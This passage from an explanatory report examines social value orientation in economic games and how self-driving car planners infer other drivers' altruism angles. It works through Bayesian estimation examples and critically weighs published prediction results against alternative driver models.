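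A single choice is hard to predict with any questionnaire, which is part of the problem. When Frei and colleagues had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma again two years later, the two choices correlated at only 0.33. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split 100 points, the correlation was 0.45. Averaging many choices by the same person would remove some of this noise, so a score should predict a person's average choice better than any single one.

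### What people expect from their partner

Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also have to guess what the other player will do. In the version that Frei and colleagues used, each player gets 60 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 100.

Under the utility formula, a player's guess changes the weight angle they need in order to cooperate. If the partner is going to defect, cooperating costs the player 20 and gives the partner 80 more, so the player cooperates when tan φ is above 20/80, or φ is above 14.0°. If the partner is going to cooperate, it costs the player 40 and gives the partner 60 more, which raises the threshold to 33.7°. For a player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, the condition is

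tan φ > (1 + p) / (4 − p)

The formula predicts that a player with a weight angle of 25° cooperates only if they think their partner is less than about 59% likely to cooperate. Trusting the partner more therefore makes this player less likely to cooperate.

Someone who wants equal payoffs does the reverse. They cooperate if they expect cooperation, because 60 each is better than 100 and 0, and defect if they expect defection, because 20 each is better than 0 and 100. Their ideal slider score is 37.48°, which is also a possible score for someone who wants the largest total payoff. But that person will cooperate whatever they expect, so two people with the same score can make opposite choices when both expect their partner to defect.

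Expectations are also related to orientation, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. People tend to overestimate how common their own orientation is, so prosocial people have a reason to expect more cooperation. Pletzer and colleagues examined the link between orientation and expectations in a 2018 meta-analysis. According to *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, there is little evidence that this link depends on which questionnaire researchers use. Some of the correlation between slider scores and cooperation may therefore come from what prosocial people believe about their partners, as well as how much they care about them.

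In repeated games, a partner's strategy can lead even selfish people to cooperate. Both prosocial and individualistic people tend to cooperate with a partner who plays tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's previous move. If they defect, their partner will defect in the next round. Competitive people generally keep defecting, because mutual cooperation would leave them no better off than their partner.

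## How does a vehicle infer another driver's orientation and plan with it?

A self-driving car has to infer another driver's social value orientation from a few seconds of motion rather than a questionnaire, and it has to do so before the gap in traffic closes. Schwarting and colleagues built a planner that estimates each driver's weight angle from their motion and uses it to predict what that driver will do next. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) credits them with introducing social value orientation to robotics and control.

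### The algorithm in five lines

The planner repeats the same five steps for as long as the car is driving:

1. Measure the positions, headings and speeds of all vehicles.
2. Update the estimated angle of every other driver.
3. Choose the car's own angle.
4. Solve the game, which gives a plan for the car and a prediction for every other vehicle.
5. Carry out the car's plan.

The car replans after carrying out the first moment of each plan, so a wrong prediction doesn't commit it to the whole manoeuvre. Step 3 is a design choice, and the rest of this section takes the car's own angle as given.

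Steps 2 and 4 depend on each other. To estimate whether a driver is at 0° or 45°, the planner has to predict how a driver at each angle would behave, which requires solving the game for each candidate angle. Solving the game also requires a reward function.

### From recordings to a utility

Schwarting and colleagues learned their reward function from the Highway 101 recordings, a public dataset called NGSIM. Their patent on the method, granted in January 2024, lists features the function can weigh: progress along the road, comfort, desired speed, tailgating, collision avoidance, position in the lane and leaving the road. One version in the patent uses the same function for every vehicle. Drivers then differ only in their angle, so the method may classify someone who just hates braking as selfish.

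With two cars, the first driver's utility at one moment, g₁, is the usual weighted sum, cos φ₁ × r₁ + sin φ₁ × r₂, with the two drivers' rewards as the payoffs. The planner adds this up over the next N time steps:

G₁ = Σ g₁(xᵏ, uᵏ, φ₁) + g₁ᴺ(xᴺ, φ₁), with k running from 0 to N − 1

Here xᵏ is the positions and speeds of all the cars at step k, and uᵏ is their steering and acceleration. The last term scores the position they end up in. Looking several steps ahead matters because braking to open a gap slows the driver immediately, while most of the benefit to the other car comes a few seconds later, too late for a one-step plan to include.

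With more than two cars, the engineer has to decide how to combine the others' rewards. *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Seferlis, 2023), a master's thesis about a similar planner, in effect adds them up. Suppose opening a gap delays a driver by 3 seconds and saves three other cars 8 seconds each. With the rewards added, the driver opens the gap if tan φ is above 3/24, which means φ is above about 7.1°. With one car to help, the threshold was 20.6°. Averaging the others' rewards would keep it at 20.6°, so the same motion can imply quite different angles depending on this choice.

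Real drivers don't always choose the best plan. Schwarting and colleagues allow for this with an exponential choice rule:

P(u₁ | x⁰, u₂, φ₁) ∝ exp(G₁)

The probability that a driver follows plan u₁, given the starting situation x⁰ and the other driver's plan u₂, is proportional to e raised to the plan's utility. In the merge from the start of the report, the lane driver either holds position, with a utility of 0, or opens the gap, with a utility of −3 cos φ + 8 sin φ. If one second is worth one unit of utility and these are the only two plans, the rule gives these probabilities:

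| Lane driver's angle | Utility of opening the gap | Probability of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −3.0 | 5% |
| 15° | −0.8 | 30% |
| 25° | 0.7 | 66% |
| 45° | 3.5 | 97% |

The probability that a driver opens the gap now rises gradually with the driver's angle instead of jumping at 20.6°. Smaller rewards make this rise more gradual. If one second were worth only a tenth of a unit, a driver at 45° would open the gap 59% of the time, and a driver at 0° would open it 43% of the time.

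Inverse reinforcement learning sets that size as it searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable under the rule. For example, if drivers choose the gentler of two plans 73% of the time, the weights should make that plan worth about 1 unit more, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73.

The most probable plan is the one with the highest utility, so the planner can use that plan as its prediction of what a driver will do. Schwarting and colleagues don't think that drivers calculate any of this. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) take the same view of their own model in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict ends, without claiming that it describes how drivers think.

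### Solving for every car at once

Each driver's best plan depends on everyone else's, so the planner can't work out each plan separately. The obvious approach, called iterated best response, is to guess a plan for everyone and then improve each plan in turn until none of them changes.

Suppose that the lane driver's best gap, in metres, is 4 plus half the merging car's speed in metres per second, and the merging driver's best speed is 8 plus half the gap. If the merging driver starts at 8 m/s, the lane driver opens a gap of 8 m. The merging driver then speeds up to 12 m/s, the lane driver widens the gap to 10 m, and the merging driver speeds up to 13 m/s. The gap and speed converge to an equilibrium of 10.7 m and 13.3 m/s.

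Here the reactions shrink each round because each driver responds to a change with a smaller one. If each responded with a larger change, the rounds would move further from any equilibrium. Seferlis points out that even in simple driving scenes the method can in theory go on forever, but a car needs a plan right away.

In the example there is a shortcut. The two rules are a pair of equations, and anyone can solve them together without going through the rounds. Schwarting and colleagues do the same for full driving plans, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These are equations that hold at the best point of a problem with constraints, apart from some unusual cases. If a driver's constraint has the form cᵢ ≤ 0, the conditions are

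∇Gᵢ = λᵢ∇cᵢ, λᵢ ≥ 0, λᵢcᵢ = 0, cᵢ ≤ 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the driver's own plan. The first condition means that no small change to the plan helps the driver unless it breaks the constraint. The multiplier λᵢ is how much utility the driver would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. For a rule about keeping clear of other cars, λᵢ is zero when the nearest car is 50 m away.

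The planner combines these conditions for every driver into a single problem and passes it to a standard solver. This removes the back-and-forth and keeps limits on steering, road edges and distances between cars as hard constraints, rather than penalties that a large enough reward could outweigh.

The solver finds only a local equilibrium, though. If its initial guess has the car merging behind a truck, it will improve that plan but may never find a better one in which the car merges ahead. The merge example also has two equilibria, "open and merge" and "hold and wait", and the KKT conditions alone don't determine which one the drivers will settle on. Seferlis's version looks for the solution with the lowest total cost, while still requiring each plan to be best for its own driver. This objective favours "open and merge", which leaves the two drivers 5 seconds better off in total, but real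 drivers might well settle on "hold and wait".

Computation speed is also still a problem. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses reinforcement learning because Nash equilibria take a long time to compute, and reinforcement learning does most of the computation before the car drives. Khakpour and colleagues use a different solver, which takes 2.1 seconds for a typical interaction. That is fast enough for a traffic simulation but too slow for a car that replans continually.

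Schwarting and colleagues also assume that everyone chooses at the same moment. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, checked when drivers in six sets of traffic recordings changed their speed. They counted two changes as concurrent if they came within 0.4 seconds of each other. In the 63 merges from a German highway dataset, 44% were concurrent and 48% were sequential. In the 225 merges from another dataset, the figures were 59% and 37%. (In the rest, only one driver measurably changed speed.)

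So the simultaneous game seems to describe roughly half of these merges reasonably well. It may also fit some of the others, because Li and colleagues found that the second driver to change speed isn't always responding to the first.

The safety constraints only keep the car clear of where the planner predicts other cars will be. If the driver in the lane speeds up when the model predicted braking, the plan can satisfy every constraint and still be dangerous, so the car has to detect the change and replan in time.

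### One inference by hand

The calculation so far starts from what drivers want and finds how they will drive, which Peters (2023) calls the forward problem in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*. Estimating an angle is the inverse problem, because the planner observes the driving and must infer what the driver wants.

Suppose a car is about to merge, and its planner considers three angles for the driver in the lane. It solves the game for each and predicts that in two seconds the driver would leave a gap of 8 m at 0°, 13 m at 45°, or 18 m at 90°. Two seconds later, the actual gap is 14 m.

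The planner scores each angle with a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve that gives a high score to a close prediction and a low one to a miss:

score = exp(−miss² / (2 × error scale²))

The error scale is the size of miss the planner expects even when the angle is right, because of noisy sensors and imperfect models. Here it is 3 m. If all three angles were equally likely to begin with, dividing each score by the total (1.492) gives the updated, or posterior, probabilities:

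| Candidate angle | Predicted gap | Miss | Score | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8 m | 6 m | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| 45° | 13 m | 1 m | 0.946 | 0.63 |
| 90° | 18 m | 4 m | 0.411 | 0.28 |

The driver is probably prosocial rather than selfish. A real planner applies the same principle, but compares whole paths and many more angles.

These probabilities depend heavily on the error scale. At 1 m, the 45° driver would get a probability above 0.99. At 10 m, the probability would be only 0.36, barely above the initial one in three. Underestimating the error scale will therefore make the planner's estimates badly overconfident.

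The starting probabilities also affect the result. Schwarting and colleagues cite questionnaire studies in which about 40% of people are individualistic and 50% prosocial. If the planner started from those figures and assigned the remaining 10% to 90°, the posteriors would be 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07. The probability of a selfish driver would hardly change, but 90° would go from a serious possibility to an unlikely one.

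More observations improve the estimate, as long as they are independent. Three separate gaps of 14 m, each with the same three predictions, would raise the probability of 45° to 0.92. Three measurements taken a tenth of a second apart would help much less, because they would probably share the same error. Seferlis's planner uses between 4 and 10 recent observations at a time, depending on the scenario.

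After scoring the angles, Schwarting and colleagues' planner uses the most likely one to predict what the driver will do next. In the example, that angle is 45° and the predicted gap is 13 m, which looks safe if the car needs 10 m to merge. But there is still a 9% chance that the driver is at 0° and would leave only 8 m. A planner that uses only the most likely angle doesn't account for that risk, although it may detect the problem when it replans.

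Schwarting and colleagues also describe a second way to score angles, which uses the exponential choice rule to measure how far the observed path is from the best one for a driver at each angle. In the two-plan merge, if the lane driver opens the gap, the posteriors for 0°, 45° and 90° are about 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50. Opening the gap is strong evidence against a selfish driver, but it doesn't distinguish a prosocial driver from an altruistic one, because both would almost certainly have done it. To tell them apart, the planner would need to observe a harder choice, such as one where the driver loses more by yielding than the other car gains.

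The planner needs only one number per driver. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) tackles the more general problem of estimating several drivers' objectives and true positions from noisy, incomplete measurements. Like Schwarting and colleagues, Peters and colleagues require the answer to be a Nash equilibrium. Their original method worked only after an interaction had finished, but Peters later extended it to work during the interaction.

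### Why the cars have to interact

Now suppose the merging car is still far from the lane driver. The driver has no reason to brake yet, whatever their angle, so the three predicted gaps are almost the same, at 13.5 m, 13.6 m and 13.7 m. If the observed gap is again 14 m and the error scale 3 m, the posteriors are 0.332, 0.333 and 0.335.

The planner has learned essentially nothing about the other driver's orientation, because its three predictions were too similar for the observation to distinguish between them. All three were accurate to within half a metre.

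A surprising observation wouldn't help much to distinguish the angles either. If the gap turned out to be 20 m, the posteriors would be 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. The predictions for all three angles would be off by more than 6 m, which suggests that something is wrong with the model (perhaps the driver is looking at their phone).

This follows from the utility formula. If nothing the driver does can affect the other car's reward, then sin φ × r₂ adds the same amount to every plan's utility and can't change which plan is best. A driver who puts any positive weight on their own reward will then maximise r₁, so a generous driver and a selfish one will drive alike on an empty road.

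The evidence from each observation grows roughly with the square of the distance between the predictions. In the first example, the predictions for 0° and 90° were 10 m apart, and in this one they are 0.2 m apart. About 2,500 independent observations like this one would therefore provide as much evidence about those two angles as one observation from the first example.

When a driver can't affect the other car's reward, the exponential rule depends only on the driver's own reward, weighted as cos φ × r₁. The weight shrinks as the angle φ grows, and at 60° it is half what it is at 0°, so the rule predicts more random driving. Someone who wanders around their lane on an empty road could therefore fit a high angle better than a low one, regardless of how much they care about others.

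When there is no interaction, the planner's estimate is mostly its starting assumption. A planner that starts with a best guess of 45° will still estimate 45° after following a driver for ten minutes on an open highway. That figure is not evidence about the driver and would be misleading if stored as such.

The same problem affects other weights that matter only when cars get close. Khakpour and colleagues fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles recorded at four intersections in Washington, D.C. One was a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic, which they couldn't estimate reliably from the recordings. When they simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, that weight was one of the two that governed collisions and turning comfort. With the fitted values, 43% of the simulated conflicts ended in a collision. None did after they set the two weights to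 meet safety and comfort targets and added a stiffer barrier against contact.

A merging car would benefit from estimating the lane driver's angle before it commits, but the driver reveals little until the car is close enough to need a response. By then, the car may have little of its merging lane left.

### The test on 92 recorded merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner's predictions on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings, in which human drivers joined a congested highway from an on-ramp. They compared four models:

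- A non-interactive baseline, in which each driver plans as if the other cars were moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.
- The game with egoistic drivers, all at 0°.
- The game with the best fixed angle for each interaction.
- The game with an angle that the planner updates as the merge unfolds.

They measured the error as the squared distance between predicted and actual positions, averaged and then divided by the baseline's error:

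| Model | Relative squared error | Reduction from baseline | Reduction from egoistic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive baseline | 1.0 | | |
| Egoistic game | 0.947 | 5.3% | |
| Best fixed angle | 0.821 | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| Updated angle | 0.753 | 24.7% | 20.5% |

The paper's main result is that social value orientation reduces prediction errors by 25%. That figure compares the full model with a baseline that ignores interaction between drivers, so part of the reduction comes from modeling how drivers respond to each other. The egoistic game also models those responses, but without the angle. Adding the angle reduces the error by about 20% relative to the egoistic game, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

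Squaring also makes the gain look bigger. The squared error was 0.753 of the baseline's, and the square root of 0.753 is about 0.868. The typical distance between the predicted and actual positions therefore fell by about 13% from the baseline, and by about 11% from the egoistic game. The published errors are all relative to the baseline, so they don't show whether 13% is a few centimetres or a few metres.

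Schwarting and colleagues let the best fixed angle differ between merges, which gives the fixed-angle model one adjustable number per merge that the egoistic game lacks. If the range of angles included 0° and they chose the one that minimised the error on that same merge, the model couldn't do worse than the egoistic game, and some of the drop from 0.947 to 0.821 was guaranteed. Another adjustable number, such as each driver's preferred speed, might have brought some of the same improvement.

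The updated angle is a better test of what a car could do, because the planner estimates it from past motion and then predicts what comes next. It beat the best fixed angle by about 8%. But an angle that changes during a merge is also more flexible, and could reflect things other than how much the driver cares about others' outcomes, such as when the driver noticed the merging car.

In the recorded merge described earlier, only two cars are players in the game, and the planner treats the 50 others in the scene as obstacles. The lane driver's estimated orientation becomes more prosocial as the driver drops back. This fits what happened on the road, but anyone watching the gap widen would have reached the same conclusion. The estimate is useful only if it improves the prediction of what the driver does next.

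Schwarting and colleagues also learned the reward function from NGSIM data, so the test covers only the kind of traffic that the model learned from. It doesn't measure how accurate the predictions would be on a city street or in another country. A set of 92 merges on congested on-ramps is also fairly small for comparing models whose errors differ by 8%.

### The simulated merge and left turn

The drivers' true angles in the recorded merges are unknown, so Schwarting and colleagues could check only whether the predicted paths were right. To check the estimated angle, they simulated a merge and set the other driver's angle to 80°. A driver at that angle is very altruistic and would give up 5.7 seconds to save another driver one second.

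At first the two cars had little effect on each other, and the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. As the self-driving car neared the end of its lane and the other driver had to respond, the estimate quickly approached 80° and became much more certain. After the merge the cars stopped interacting, the uncertainty grew again, and the estimate drifted away from 80°, although the driver's actual angle had not changed. The estimate from the middle of the merge was therefore more accurate than the final one.

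The simulation shows that the method can recover a driver's weight angle when that angle is fixed, as it was by design for the simulated driver. A human driver may not have a fixed angle. The same caution applies to Seferlis's results, because he also set the drivers' true angles. The average prediction error in his simulations came close to zero, but in all but one scenario every starting guess was within 20° of the true angle.

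The other simulation was an unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The self-driving car waited while two egoistic cars drove straight through. A third, altruistic car slowed down, which widened the gap in front of it, and the self-driving car turned. In heavy traffic, a car that waited for the road to clear completely might never turn.

| Test | Other drivers | Did the researchers know the true angles? | What the test checked |
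|---|---|---|---|
| 92 highway merges | Recorded humans | No | Whether predicted paths matched real ones |
| Highway merge | Simulated, at 80° | Yes | Whether the estimate reached the true angle |
| Unprotected left turn | Simulated, egoistic and altruistic | Yes | Whether the car waited and turned at the right times |

Some later accounts confuse the recorded merges with the simulated left turns. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* describes the researchers as inferring cooperation from human-driven cars in both merges and left turns, but the cars in the left turn were simulated. A Wired article quoted in MIT News' *Predicting people's driving personalities* attributes the 25% improvement to a simulated merge and describes it as applying to the vehicles' on-road performance as well as their predictions. The improvement was in predicting the behavior of recorded human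 drivers, and none of the tests put a self-driving car on the road. MIT News wrote at the time that the system wasn't yet robust enough for real roads.

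## Does the orientation improve prediction over other driver models?

An orientation is worth estimating if it predicts drivers better than other equally adaptable models. Schwarting and colleagues' 2019 test didn't settle this, because it compared their model only with a non-interactive baseline and simpler versions of itself. Later researchers changed what the weight applies to and how a planner estimates it. Their results suggest that estimating something about each driver slightly improves short-term prediction, but they don't suggest that it has to be the driver's concern for others.

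### A planner with 22 types of driver

*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for forced merges, where a car must join the highway before its ramp ends. The planner replaces the continuous angle with the four standard labels and also estimates what each driver wants for themselves.

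The planner uses three personal goals: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, arriving sooner, and avoiding changes of speed or lane. A driver can care about one of them, two equally or all three equally, which makes seven sets of weights. Pairing each set with each of the competitive, egoistic and prosocial labels gives 21 types of driver. Altruists add only one more type, for a total of 22, because their own goals don't affect their choices.

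This partly fixes a weakness of the 2019 model, which could misclassify a dislike of braking as selfishness. But the planner still can't always distinguish the two. A driver who holds their speed while another car tries to merge might be an egoist who hates braking, an egoist in a hurry or a competitor. The planner can correctly predict that this driver won't yield even if it can't identify the reason.

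The planner starts by treating all 22 types as equally likely. Seven are competitive, so it gives any driver a 32% chance of being competitive. That is more than twice the share measured with Triple Dominance and about twelve times the share measured with the slider. The planner then updates the probabilities as it observes the driver, much as in the earlier example with three candidate angles. It uses all the probabilities to predict what the driver will do, whereas the 2019 planner used only the most likely angle.

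The planner chooses its own path from up to 225 options, each 6 seconds long. It arranges them in a decision tree, where paths that begin the same way share a branch. It discards every path that includes a stretch where a collision is more than 50% likely, then picks the remaining path with the highest expected reward. The reward depends on progress and is zero after a collision.

This is a loose safety rule. For example, in a single step with one other car nearby, a path with a reward of 0.9 if it succeeds and a 40% risk of collision has an expected reward of 0.54. The planner would prefer it to a completely safe path with a reward of 0.5.

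The planner also predicts the same behaviour from the lane driver whether its own car merges or waits, rather than solving a game between the drivers. An earlier version of the work, *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, acknowledges this limitation and says that predicting reactions would take too much computation. In practice, the car starts to merge, observes what the other driver does and replans every half second.

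Li, Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on 6,774 vehicle paths from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The average error along the path was below 4 m, even for predictions covering 9 seconds. They didn't compare this error with any other predictor's, so it's hard to judge how good it is. For a car that steadily accelerates at 0.5 m/s², assuming constant speed would give an average error of 3 m over 6 seconds.

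In driving tests, the planner completed all 75 merges in recorded highD traffic and all 200 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The recorded cars can't react to the planner's car, so they can't brake if it cuts them off. In one recording, a driver changes lanes to make room for the human who was merging at the time, which also makes room for the planner's car.

In 50 of the CARLA runs, none of the other cars was programmed to yield, but the planner still merged every time. With no cooperation to detect, it must have succeeded by finding gaps. It might have done just as well in the other 150 runs without estimating orientation, but the researchers didn't test this. The earlier paper did compare its planner with a controller based on a leader-and-follower game, but the other cars in that simulation followed the researchers' own driver model, which gave their planner an advantage.

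### Weighing the gap instead of the other driver

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, replaced the other driver's reward with one that both drivers share. Their "interaction preference value" is the angle θ in

U = cos θ × individual reward + sin θ × group reward

The individual reward is for making progress and staying close to the intended path. The group reward is for keeping the two cars apart. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so the new formula counts it as a group reward instead of assigning it to "own payoff" or "other's payoff". This changes what the angle means, because a driver with a high value may be considerate or may just be afraid of crashing.

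The researchers filmed a Shanghai intersection during rush hour and identified 613 encounters between a car turning left and a car coming straight through. To estimate a driver's orientation, they scored many candidate values much as the 2019 planner does, but took a weighted average of them instead of picking the most likely one.

Estimating the value reduced the average prediction error by 9.0% and the error at the end of the predicted path by 14.5%. The baseline was the same model without the estimation step, so this is a clearer test of the estimate than anything in the forced-merging study. The gain is similar to that of the 2019 model, which reduced the typical distance error by about 11% compared with the egoistic game. However, the new result covers only predictions 1.2 seconds ahead at one intersection, and the researchers set the model's other parameters using the same recordings.

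The estimated values also seem to depend on the situation. This table shows averages for the drivers turning left, converted to degrees:

| What the driver did | Average value | Initial time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Went first, with a cooperative value | 15° | 2.8 s |
| Went first, with a competitive value | −19° | 3.5 s |
| Yielded | 11° | −5.6 s |

(A negative gap means that the oncoming car was ahead.)

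The drivers who looked competitive tended to start with more time to spare, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They didn't leave significantly smaller safety gaps than the cooperative ones. A driver with plenty of time can speed up and clear the intersection without inconveniencing anyone, and the model may score this as competitive.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that drivers sometimes accelerate to show that they won't yield. In one encounter, the oncoming driver slows down and the turning driver accelerates, which the model scores as competitive. Once the turning driver has a safe lead, they slow down and their score becomes cooperative. If the acceleration was a signal, the changing score reflects how the two drivers coordinated, and the turning driver's concern for the other may not have changed.

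The researchers repeated the estimate for this encounter with two other reward functions. All three showed the same trend, so the change in score probably isn't due to the choice of reward function, although the exact values did depend on it.

### An angle from two speeds

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, wanted to know whether a driver in the next lane would yield to a car changing lanes or pass it. Their method calculates the driver's orientation directly from how far the two vehicles move between one measurement and the next:

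angle = arctan (distance moved by the lane-changing car / distance moved by the other driver)

The driver's angle depends only on the ratio of the two vehicles' speeds. If both travel at the same speed, the driver gets 45° and counts as prosocial. A driver stuck in a stationary queue beside a moving car gets 90° and counts as purely altruistic.

In two simulated lane changes, the car starts at 30 m/s. The other driver starts at 42 m/s and later yields in one, and starts at 40 m/s and passes in the other. The formula gives starting angles of 35.5° for the driver who yields and 36.9° for the one who passes, so at first the passing driver looks slightly more considerate. The angle rises when a driver brakes, which can help a planner detect that the driver is already yielding, but it doesn't indicate why the driver is braking.

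The method combines the angle with relative speed, acceleration and distance to estimate the probability that the driver will yield. It treats these four measurements as independent once the driver's intention is known. But the angle and the relative speed contain much of the same information, so the method partly counts it twice. Suppose the observed relative speed is four times as likely when the driver intends to yield as when they intend to pass. If the two intentions were equally likely beforehand, the chance of yielding is now 80%. If the angle only repeats this evidence and the method counts it again, the estimate rises to 94%.

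Wang, Jin and colleagues trained this part of the system on 36 lane changes from the Highway 101 recordings, with the other driver yielding in 16 and passing in 20. They used the angle to help decide which cases to label as yielding, so it isn't surprising that drivers with that label had higher angles. They don't report how accurately the system estimated intentions, but they cite a neural network by Kherroubi and colleagues that estimated yielding with over 99% accuracy from vehicle states and data sent between vehicles. That network used different data, so its accuracy isn't a direct comparison, but it shows that an estimator can do well without an orientation.

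The researchers instead report how well a car drives when it has the estimates. They used reinforcement learning to train a car in simulation, then tested it 5,000 times. It crashed in 7.52% of the tests, compared with 14.84% for the best of five systems without the estimates. They didn't test a version that left out only the angle, so the other three measurements may account for the improvement. The simulated drivers also set their speed with a standard car-following formula that has no altruism weight, so when they slowed down, there was no underlying concern for others to detect.

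### Would any adjustable number do as well?

An extra parameter improves a driver model's predictions only if the pattern it was fitted to continues, and a driver's behaviour usually does continue for a second or two, whatever the cause.

Suppose a driver who hasn't noticed a merging car is slowing down at 0.5 m/s² for an upcoming exit. An egoistic model that predicts constant speed will be wrong by 0.36 m after 1.2 seconds. A model that keeps updating the driver's orientation angle may classify the driver as prosocial and predict continued slowing. This prediction will be more accurate, even though the driver isn't yielding to the merging car. A model that simply updated the driver's preferred speed could do just as well.

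A fair test would therefore compare the angle with another adjustable number, such as preferred speed, and update both equally often from the same observations. None of the three studies did this. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues comes closest, but their baseline doesn't estimate anything about the individual driver. Their comparison therefore shows that the estimate is useful, but not that it is useful because it captures a social motive.

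The studies can't be ranked against each other because they used recordings from different places (German highways, a Shanghai intersection and a Californian highway) and measured different things. The results don't show, for example, whether a model that reduced error by 9% at 1.2 seconds would beat one whose error was below 4 m at 9 seconds.

### Models without an altruism weight

*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews five families of driver models, based on utility, neural networks, graphs, social forces and human cognition. Orientation models are usually utility-based. A social-force model, by contrast, treats a driver as if their goal pulled them forward and nearby vehicles pushed them away, so it doesn't need to specify how much the driver cares about others.

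Some models keep the idea of consideration but define it differently. In 2018, Sun and colleagues defined courtesy by how much worse off one driver makes another, so an engineer has to choose a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is a lane driver who holds their speed, and only harm counts. Speeding up to delay a merging car by 4 seconds is then discourteous, but opening a gap that saves it 8 seconds earns no credit. If the baseline is an empty lane, holding speed already delays the merging car by 8 seconds, so a courteous driver has a reason to open the gap. An altruism weight counts the 8 seconds in either case.

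Learned predictors, which find patterns in recorded driving without anyone specifying what drivers want, are a more demanding comparison. The forced-merging planner contains a neural network, but Li, Liu and colleagues trained it to imitate their own driver model so that the planner would run faster. That network can't show whether one trained directly on human driving would predict better.

### What decides who merges first?

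The starting positions and speeds of two cars may predict a merge better than the drivers' preferences do. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) tested this in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* with nine pairs of people. Each person controlled the speed of one car as two lanes merged into one. Neither had the right of way, and the cars would always collide if both held their speed.

Each pair repeated 11 starting situations ten times. In ten of the situations, the cars differed in position, speed or both. In five of those ten, the same car merged first for every pair in every trial that didn't end in a collision. In another, only one trial went the other way. In the remaining four, the same car usually went first.

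The study's fitted statistical model lets us compare the effect of the starting position with the differences between pairs. The table gives the chance that the left driver merges first when both cars start at the same speed. The advantage is how far ahead the left car would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed.

| Left driver's advantage | Pair in which the left driver went first least | Pair in which the left driver went first most |
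|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 24% | 54% |
| 2 m | 76% | 92% |
| 4 m | 97% | 99% |

Which pair is driving matters a good deal when neither car is ahead, but hardly at all when one is 4 m ahead. The difference between the two pairs has about the same effect as moving one car 1.2 m. If orientation works in the same way, estimating it would improve prediction mainly when the cars are nearly level.

The experiment probably understates how often close calls happen. The researchers avoided most situations where they expected the advantage to switch from one driver to the other. They also told people to keep their initial speed if they could, and each person met the same opponent 110 times. The researchers didn't measure anyone's orientation, so the differences between pairs could have come from habit or skill.

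Even so, the results are a reason to be careful when interpreting recorded traffic. Other researchers had labelled highway drivers "courteous" if they let a merging car in and "rude" if they overtook it first. Siebinga and colleagues point out that the courteous drivers may have let the car in only because they were further back. The same problem could affect an inferred angle if the reward function doesn't fully account for the cars' positions and speeds.

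### Do drivers maximise a reward?

People in the Delft experiment chose a level of acceleration, kept it for a while and then switched to another, whereas many reward-maximising models assume that drivers adjust their speed continuously. Siebinga and colleagues think that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and stick to it until it stops working.

This could mislead a planner that keeps updating an angle. If a driver holds a steady speed and suddenly brakes, a model of continuous optimisation may treat the change as a shift from selfish to prosocial. The driver may have kept the same preferences and only just decided that the old plan wouldn't work. The Delft researchers have proposed a different kind of model, in which drivers communicate through their motion and change plans when the risk they perceive becomes too high.

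*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a reward-maximising driver model against real driving. The model was rebuilt from an existing planner, which had learned its reward function through inverse reinforcement learning. The study checked the model's tactical behaviour, such as the decision to change lanes, separately from its operational behaviour, meaning how it steers and accelerates. The operational behaviour didn't match that of human drivers.

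The result doesn't show that the 2019 orientation model would fail the same test, because the researchers rebuilt a different model. But both models learned their reward functions in the same general way, and adding an altruism weight wouldn't by itself make a model switch between steady levels of acceleration as people do. A model that gets the details of acceleration wrong could still predict who will go first, which may be enough for deciding whether to merge, but it is less reliable for judging exactly how much room the car will have.

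Siebinga and colleagues recommend testing planners in simulation and also testing the driver models they use on natural human driving. Simulated drivers can make a planner look better than it is, especially when they follow the same model the planner uses to predict them. Neither the forced-merging planner nor the systems from Shanghai and the 2025 study drove a real car on a public road in these tests.

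## Does a driver's motion reveal the same trait as the questionnaire?

An inferred angle can help a planner predict a car's path even if it measures nothing lasting about the driver, but papers on planners often claim that it does measure something lasting. Wang and colleagues list the Slider Measure and inference from a person's observed decisions as alternative ways to measure the same orientation. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, call the orientation "a typical interpersonal trait", and *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* uses the angle to characterise each individual's personality. If these claims are right, an engineer could use questionnaire scores to fill a simulator with realistic drivers, and a driver who made room once would be likely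 to do it again.

### What a fixed weight angle scores on the slider

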